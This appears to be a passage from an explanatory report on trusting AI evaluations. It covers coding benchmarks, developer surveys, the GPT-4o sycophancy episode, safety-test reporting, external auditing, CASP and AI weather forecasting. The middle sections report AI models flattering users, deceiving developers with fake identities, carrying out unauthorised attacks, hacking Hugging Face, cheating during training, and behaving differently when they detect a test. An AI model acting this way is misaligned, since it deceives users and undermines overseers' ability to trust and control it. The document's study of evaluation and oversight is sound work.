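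The new version also has 43 percent more blockers, which alone can lower a model's score a great deal even if the model is no worse at programming. A model that satisfies each blocker 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would clear all of them in 56 percent of tasks with seven blockers ($0.92^7$), but in only 43 percent of tasks with ten ($0.92^{10}$). The stricter standard may be justified, since a single security hole is reason enough to refuse a change, but it is sometimes stricter than the one the projects applied. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and its reviewers frequently found subtle faults in the merged code.

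No maintainer looks at the finished solutions, so the score predicts what the maintainer would decide. One advantage over METR's method is that a fixed list applies the same criteria to every model, whereas METR's reviewers turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. But a fixed list doesn't allow for good solutions that its author failed to imagine, so Cognition asked its maintainers to write alternative solutions to reduce that risk.

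Cognition has a stake in the benchmark it hosts, because it sells a coding agent and trains its own coding models, including the SWE series. It published the new version even though SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models to sixth. SWE-2 lost 26.1 points, slightly fewer than the 26.5 lost by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so its fall can be explained without supposing that Cognition had fitted it to the old test.

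Cognition is also a customer of Anthropic, whose model ranked first. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, one of the creators of FrontierCode, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. That may simply be the opinion of someone who tests models for a living, and a company that pays for models has good reason to want an accurate ranking. Outsiders can't easily check the ranking because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. Cognition's claim that FrontierCode makes 81 percent fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro also rests on its own analysis. Lu and colleagues apply that figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all errors in another.

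Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, takes its *FrontierCode 1.1* scores from Cognition's leaderboard. It labels that benchmark "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### Programmers who thought they were faster

A programmer who distrusts all these scores can try a tool, but it is hard to judge whether it helps. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who worked more slowly when they used AI but thought it had made them faster. They had no easy way to notice the slowdown, because they couldn't know how long the same task would have taken without AI.

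The result surprised METR's researchers, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR wrote in 2026 that the maintainers' review made the result slightly less surprising. If much of the code that passes the tests still needs work, programmers may use the time they save on typing to read and repair it.

The trial tested older tools, so it can't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 slow anyone down. Its lesson about impressions is more likely to still hold, because a faster tool doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

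### Falling trust in the Stack Overflow survey

The best-known figures on programmers' trust come from an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of AI tools rose from 44 percent of respondents in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Opinions of the tools worsened. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) report respondents' answers about the tools' accuracy, and Tech.co's *Survey* reports the share with a favourable view, which was 77 percent in 2023.

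| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

The respondents aren't a random sample. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, they choose to take part, and frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the invitation. Stack Overflow also stands to gain from the result, because it sells its users' answers to AI companies as a way to make their systems more trustworthy.

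Stack Overflow published its 2026 survey, with 30,903 responses, in October. It had reworded the question about AI use and no longer asked respondents whether they were professional developers, so comparisons with earlier years are risky. Trust may have stopped falling. The training company Ardan Labs, in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), says the results show "where confidence is growing".

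Trust may have fallen in 2025 partly because the tools had reached more people, including sceptics who had held out until their employers or colleagues pushed them, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Of every 100 respondents, 62 used AI tools in 2024 and 79 in 2025. Suppose the question about trust covered only users, the original 62 still trusted the tools at the old rate of 43 percent, and none of the 17 newcomers trusted them. Overall trust would then have been 34 percent ($0.43 \times 62/79$), still slightly above the 33 percent that Stack Overflow found. Unless the 2025 survey attracted a different mix of people, existing users must have lost trust too.

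Worry about jobs could also make programmers view AI less favourably. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) mentions in its headline growing distrust over how AI may affect their work. But programmers can fear for their jobs because the tool is accurate, so this worry explains the fall in favourable views better than the fall in trust in accuracy.

Disappointment with advertised scores is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in trust, though the revelations about coding benchmarks came too late to have caused it. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the survey ran from 29 May to 23 June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's audit and nine before METR's review. The controversy over Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena came earlier, in April 2025, but it concerned votes on a chatbot's answers, while survey respondents were rating the accuracy of tools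 they used at work.

The evidence best supports experience of errors as the reason programmers' trust fell. Nearly half of the respondents to Stack Overflow's survey (47.1 percent) used AI tools every day, so they had many chances to see mistakes. Most respondents said they spent more time than they had expected fixing AI-written code, which The Decoder describes as often "almost right, but not quite". The same description fits a change that passes every test but fails a maintainer's review. If programmers tend to overrate the help they get from AI, as they did in METR's trial, that should have kept their trust high rather than lowered it.

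Even so, "more than they had expected" is consistent with advertising having some influence. Programmers' expectations may have come partly from launch announcements with high scores on SWE-bench Verified, as well as from colleagues, employers and their own first successes with the tools.

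## Safety tests that AI companies run on their own models

A safety test is meant to find a product's mistakes before anyone uses it, whereas programmers learn about a coding tool's mistakes by using it. The company uses its own result to help decide whether to release the product. Outsiders often can't repeat these tests, because they don't have the unreleased model or because the company keeps the questions secret for security reasons. The company may also prefer a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, since a high one can delay the release.

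### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

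OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why, in the company's view, an update made its model more flattering. During training, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

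Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total reward depends on how much weight the users' ratings get.

| Weight of users' ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

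If two engineers each propose a change that adds 20 points of weight, either change passes when they test it alone. With both in place, training starts to favour flattery. (OpenAI's real changes also involved memory and fresher data, so the example simplifies a good deal.)

### The testers who thought the model felt wrong

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Evidence | Result | Effect on the decision |
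|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Decided the matter |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A model trained this way should do well on that measure whether or not it has become more helpful, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Users also rate an answer right after receiving it, before they have acted on any bad advice. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, since nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

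OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the expert checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to identify why. The testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's account also doesn't include how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about most updates, a rule that let them stop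 a launch would have blocked many good ones.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would list known limitations with each update. Users can check whether OpenAI publishes these limitations, but not how much weight it gives testers' opinions when they conflict with quantitative results.

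### What specialists need from a weapons test

OpenAI could undo the flattery within days because users and staff saw it in ordinary conversations. It would be dangerous to wait for ordinary use to show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so specialists have to judge that risk largely from the reports that companies publish with their models. STREAM, a reporting standard, has 28 criteria covering what specialists need to know: the danger being tested, the questions and grading, how the company ran the model, the results and their uncertainty, the comparison with people, and the reasoning from the scores to a conclusion about risk.

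*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for three models from spring 2025. The report on OpenAI's o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the one on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

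None of the three reports gave an example question, stated what result would disprove the company's conclusion, or fully described how the company had tried to get the best performance from the model. The last omission matters when a low score favors the company, because a model can score much lower with one attempt at each question than with several. Specialists also need to know whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

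The question format can hide progress too. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the organisation SecureBio, contains questions about problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested the same models on its harder, recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct choice.

| Version of the test | o1 (older) | o3 (newer) |
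|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology. One explanation is that models were already scoring as high as they could on the easier version of the test. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI hadn't concealed anything.

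Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts and found that Gemini had beaten them on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This changes how the results look, because a score below the experts' is a natural reason to rule out danger. (The comparison is unfair to the virologists, who had taken the harder version of SecureBio's test.)

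Anthropic tested its model on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. A specialist can't tell from Anthropic's description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. With so few questions, a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details of their safety tests. An example question might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data. Reed and colleagues think that publishing a single example, with dangerous details removed, would usually be safe. When a company cited security for an omission, they gave it credit if an outside party had confirmed the missing details. But Google had no security reason to leave out the experts' scores, because other researchers had already published them.

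All three reports came out before the standard, so the companies weren't ignoring it. These companies were also among the most open in the industry, since some competitors had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to compare. McCaslin was also the lead author of STREAM, and other specialists might choose different criteria. Even a complete report would only help readers recognise a bad test and wouldn't guarantee that the test was good.

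### A release that failed OpenAI's own tests

Internal tests sometimes stop a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, about staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* calls the decision a delay, which is also reasonable, since OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model.

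Scrapping Astra 6.1 was expensive for OpenAI. The decision came a day before DevDay, its event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson expects some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt, but he notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The decision also fits what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode. In early 2025 the company used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in 2026 a result on deception helped stop a launch.

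One shelved model shows that test results can stop a release, but not how often they do, because outsiders don't know how many models OpenAI released despite worrying results. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor has faults, because a company that only required each model to be no worse than the last would keep those faults. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers.

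GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model might attack because it infers that nothing is at stake, or behave well because it infers that someone is watching. The institute was still concerned, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A competitor with weaker principles could use the delay to catch up. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the risk inside the company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited two reasons for stronger safeguards. One was an incident involving OpenAI's own models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical"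 threshold for cyberattack ability.

### Employee-like access

Outside evaluators could check a company's tests, but in January 2026 they often had limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

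In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. In October Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, the organisation that had studied SWE-bench. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. METR will see more than the public does and will publish its conclusions.

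Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others in the field, which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. Some redaction is hard to avoid if a report might contain instructions for an attack. A reasonable compromise would let METR state publicly where it had to cut findings and whether the cuts affected its conclusions.

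OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

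### Why access is not evidence

Even generous access may produce little that the public can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. For example, in a METR investigation that summer, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had communicated. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI examined that question itself and reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that the training had then reinforced it. OpenAI's admission was frank, but outsiders had no independent account to compare it with.

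Companies usually have outsiders test the final version of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to look at training too, because it expects that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through and then become hidden without going away. Apollo tested intermediate versions from one experimental run of o3 that had no safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. The experiment shows that such behaviour can change greatly during training. It does not show that a final test would miss the behaviour, because the tendency was still visible late in the run.

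Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. This would help outside readers because a company's claim that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour, for example, can be shown to be false. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access.

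To repeat a test on a company's model, evaluators normally have to let the company see their questions or get access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Companies usually won't share the weights. In summer 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google tried a way to keep both the questions and the weights private, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Both sides approved the code in advance. They then sent the encrypted questions and weights to a sealed part of a computer, and its hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

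This would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, because the developer never sees the questions. But the test still depended partly on Google, whose services verified the hardware's report, and AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. The pilot demonstrated a method of testing, but Google received a confidential report and no safety score was made public, so users learned nothing about how safe Gemini was.

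### Auditors who need their clients

An outside evaluator may still depend on the company for money. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts credits for using the models of several of them, including Google DeepMind. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings, and says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies. A consulting firm that also sold services built on a developer's models would find the second condition difficult to meet. (Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture.)

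An auditor paid a fixed fee can still lose income by reporting harsh findings. If it has five clients of equal size and a harsh report drives one away, it loses 20 percent of its income. Few companies build the most powerful models, so each client is likely to matter a lot. The auditor may be able to keep a client without lying, by agreeing to a narrower scope or accepting the company's explanation where it might have asked for another test.

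AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditor. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that none depends on a single funder. The auditors would receive each model at least a week before release and publish the results at launch. But each company would tell the auditor which tests it wanted, so it could still avoid those it expected to do badly on.

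Governments could do some of the work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in other industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and security. In a large jurisdiction, the public body might need hundreds of employees. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would instead have experts outside the companies assess whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for independent verification. A market should attract more experts, but it may also reward the least demanding auditor if companies can choose who audits them.

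### Published frameworks and compulsory audits

State laws have begun to require some of these practices. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the laws in California and New York.

| Law | Main requirements | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
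| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits with a public summary | Audits from January 2028 |

Outsiders can hold a company to a framework it has published, and California gives some protection to employees who see the company break it. But the company writes the framework itself, and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and adds an outside auditor to check compliance. This is useful but narrower than assessing whether a model is safe. The GPT-4o launch might well have passed an audit against OpenAI's procedures at the time, because OpenAI ran its usual tests but gave the wrong ones more weight. Developers also commission the audits themselves, so the law alone doesn't end the auditors' dependence on their clients.

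### What a certificate could add

Even a careful company may have trouble proving that it is careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose an AI system is worth $100,000 to a hospital if it is safe and $40,000 if it isn't, and half the systems on sale are safe. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay about $70,000 for any of them, so a company gets no higher price for its safety work.

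Publishing more test results doesn't fully solve this, because buyers can't verify them. A company also takes a risk when it documents its model's weaknesses, because regulators, competitors and people who might sue could use that information against it. Saying little avoids this risk, which may be one reason the reports in the STREAM comparison left so much out.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certificates based on how a system affects people in actual use. A hospital could compare certificates without understanding a virology test. Experiments and surveys can examine whether the certificates would make the public trust AI more.

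Certificates of this kind could not be used to decide whether to release a new model, since there would be no outcomes to measure yet. They would also have to be updated as the product changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and a certificate awarded in March 2025 would not have covered the version that flattered users in April.

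## Tests run by the specialists: protein structure and weather

Weather forecasters and biologists who predict protein structures were testing their methods long before AI companies took an interest, so a company that wanted to impress them had to do well on a test it hadn't designed.

### Blind targets

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Laboratories can easily read the order of the amino acids, but experiments to find the shape are slow and sometimes fail. For half a century, scientists have tried to calculate the shape from the order.

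In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did less well in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) mentions one possible reason, "postdiction", in which researchers "predict" structures they already know. To rule this out, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994.

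Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet released, or are still working out. Teams receive only the order of each protein's amino acids and typically have three weeks to submit their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results. The assessors know each team only by a number, so they can't favour a famous laboratory. The organisers also choose proteins that are harder than average, so a team can't raise its score by picking easy ones.

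The main score is GDT-TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four figures:

$$\text{GDT-TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

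An older measure, the root mean square error, can make a good prediction look bad. Suppose a prediction places 90 of 100 amino acids perfectly, but a loose tail of ten is 30 ångströms off. The root mean square error is 9.5 ångströms ($\sqrt{0.1 \times 30^2}$), the same as if every amino acid were 9.5 ångströms out of place. The first prediction has a GDT-TS of 90 and the second 0. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues treat a GDT-TS of 20 as random, 50 as the right overall shape, and anything above 95 as equal to a model built from experimental data.

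### AlphaFold2 and an unsolved crystal

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Its program AlphaFold ranked first but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, reached a median GDT-TS of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best entries scored below 60.

The official ranking makes AlphaFold2's lead look even larger. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. But *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that CASP ranks groups by Z-scores. These measure how far a result is above the average entry, so the totals don't mean that AlphaFold2 was 2.6 times as accurate.

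The assessors were suspicious at first. At an online meeting in August 2020, before he knew that group 427 was DeepMind, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, tested the predictions using X-ray data for a receptor protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but it loses the phases of the waves, which researchers need to calculate the protein's shape. A predicted model can help them recover the phases if it is already close to the true structure. AlphaFold2's prediction, which scored about 80, was close enough for the team to solve the structure readily. The next best groups scored about 55, and local errors made their models poor starting points.

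The answer didn't exist yet, so nobody could have leaked it. The check also came close to testing what biologists want from a prediction, which is help with a structure they can't solve by themselves.

Moult closed the 2020 conference by saying that the problem was solved for single protein chains, and Lupas and colleagues describe this as the consensus. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A lead this large might have persuaded biologists under looser rules too, so their trust can't be credited entirely to CASP's design. But even with blind targets, one expert first suspected cheating, and it took a further test to answer him. DeepMind would have had a harder time answering that suspicion if it had announced a score of 92.4 on proteins it had chosen itself.

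CASP left other questions open. DeepMind had not yet published its method in full, so Lupas and colleagues had to describe it from a conference talk and other experts' opinions. The contest also scored only static shapes, while biologists want to know how a protein reaches its shape, how it moves and what it binds to. A high rank can also mislead. For the receptor protein, 12 of the top 20 groups submitted the output of a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes.

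### Pangu-Weather on ECMWF's computers

Weather forecasts can be tested without keeping the answers secret, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, checks its forecasts against the weather that follows. Its main system, the IFS, calculates the weather from the laws of physics. AI models instead learn patterns from past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere over recent decades.

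By 2023 several developers had reported that their AI models matched or beat the IFS. ECMWF installed one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, on its own computers. Huawei had started its test forecasts from ERA5. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) instead started Pangu-Weather from the same current data as the IFS and judged both systems with ECMWF's usual tools.

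| What ECMWF checked | Pangu-Weather compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Average error in the upper air after day three | About equal |
| Tendency to err in one direction | Grew faster with time |
| Recognising hot summer days in Europe, six days ahead | Somewhat better |
| Position of tropical cyclones | About equal |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Clearly too weak |
| Fine detail on the map | Blurred |

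Some of the blurring came from Pangu-Weather's coarser grid, and some probably came from its training, which rewarded a low root mean square error. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town with winds of 100 km/h or missing it and leaving the air still.

| Forecast | Error if the storm hits | Error if it misses | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 0 | 100 | 71 |
| 50 km/h | 50 | 50 | 50 |

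The second forecast gets the better score even though the wind will certainly not be 50 km/h. A model trained on this metric learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out storms and other extremes, so the researchers also checked smoothness and bias. A developer that published only the average error could truthfully have said that its model was as good as the IFS.

### A tester becomes a developer

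ECMWF then built its own AI model, the AIFS, and put it into operation beside the IFS on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20 percent and about a thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast. These are a developer's figures for its own product, like Epic's for its sepsis model.

But ECMWF has to present its results each year to a committee from the national weather services that use its forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AIFS typically has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the IFS in the medium range. It is much better at locating tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength. The committee noted that the AIFS performed about as well as several other AI models, and that its skill had dipped slightly over the previous year. It also welcomed the information that ECMWF had provided to help users "build trust".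 The committee is a friendly audience, since it represents ECMWF's member and partner countries, but those countries can compare the forecasts with their own weather.

The AIFS has also failed in public. After a good start, it began to produce blobs of impossible rain, called "Rain Pox" in slides by ECMWF (2026), far from any real weather system. One cause was an update to the IFS that changed the soil moisture data the AIFS uses to start its forecasts.

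Before the next IFS update, ECMWF tested how it would affect the AI models. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, report that the update improved the IFS but worsened the forecasts from Google's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS. Their developers had fine-tuned all three on data from earlier versions of the IFS. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet, which had no such tuning, were hardly affected. An accuracy figure for a system like these therefore applies only while its input data stay the same.

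ECMWF retrained the AIFS, and its *Confirmation* scheduled version 2 to launch with the update on 12 May 2026. ECMWF also stopped running the four outside models, which it considered increasingly out of date, ending a regular public comparison between its own AI model and its rivals'. Anyone can still run the outside models on ECMWF's open data, and the German, Canadian and American weather services now publish their own AI forecasts.

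AI hasn't replaced the physics model, the IFS. The AIFS works on a 31-kilometre grid and the IFS on a 9-kilometre grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail. The AIFS also takes its starting conditions from the same process as the IFS.

Hurricane forecasters have gone further, as *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. By the end of that season, the model was among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms, so AI models don't inevitably underestimate the strength of cyclones. In October 2026 it predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana.

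One storm is weak evidence, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, had compiled track errors for 2026 up to early September. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, used Franklin's figures in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) to show that DeepMind's track forecasts had been more accurate than the center's own. Lowry calls the model the "gold standard", and he bases his confidence on a record of forecasts and outcomes that Google didn't compile.

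### Record heat and the choice of truth

Independent specialists can still disagree about a result. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physics model was better than three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, when the weather broke local records. The AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. The University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* presented the finding to the public.

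Two papers in October 2026 challenged that conclusion. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI models in the April study each gave a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. In the storm example, if researchers look only at the days when the storm hits, the forecast of 100 km/h is perfect and the forecast of 50 is always far too low, because they leave out the days when the forecast of 100 was a false alarm. Even an ideal forecast of the average would fail such a test.

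Forecasters usually deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts break a heat record, the chance of a record is about 30 percent. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none), so lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, the better AI model, WeatherNext 2, scored 24 percent lower than the physics ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast.

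The result depends on the baseline here too. Weather services normally correct a physics forecast for its known errors before they issue it. A simple correction lowered the physics ensemble's Brier score by 14 percent, which cuts WeatherNext 2's lead to about 12 percent ($1 - 0.76/0.86$). The correction also reduced the share of completely missed records to about WeatherNext 2's level.

The "truth" was less certain than one might expect. Wessel and colleagues counted record-breaking cases, each being one place at one time, in two of ECMWF's own descriptions of the weather in 2022.

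| Source | Record-breaking cases |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational data | 795,818 |
| ERA5 | 622,799 |
| Both | 317,268 |

The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the operational data. When scored against ERA5, they lost most of their lead, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some hours. An AI model trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in forecasts for 2020. Each model did best on the kind of data that its developers had used to train or tune it. The researchers then scored forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent lower than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19 percent lower at three and a half. Station readings feed into both datasets, so they aren't fully independent, but they are the closest thing to a neutral benchmark.

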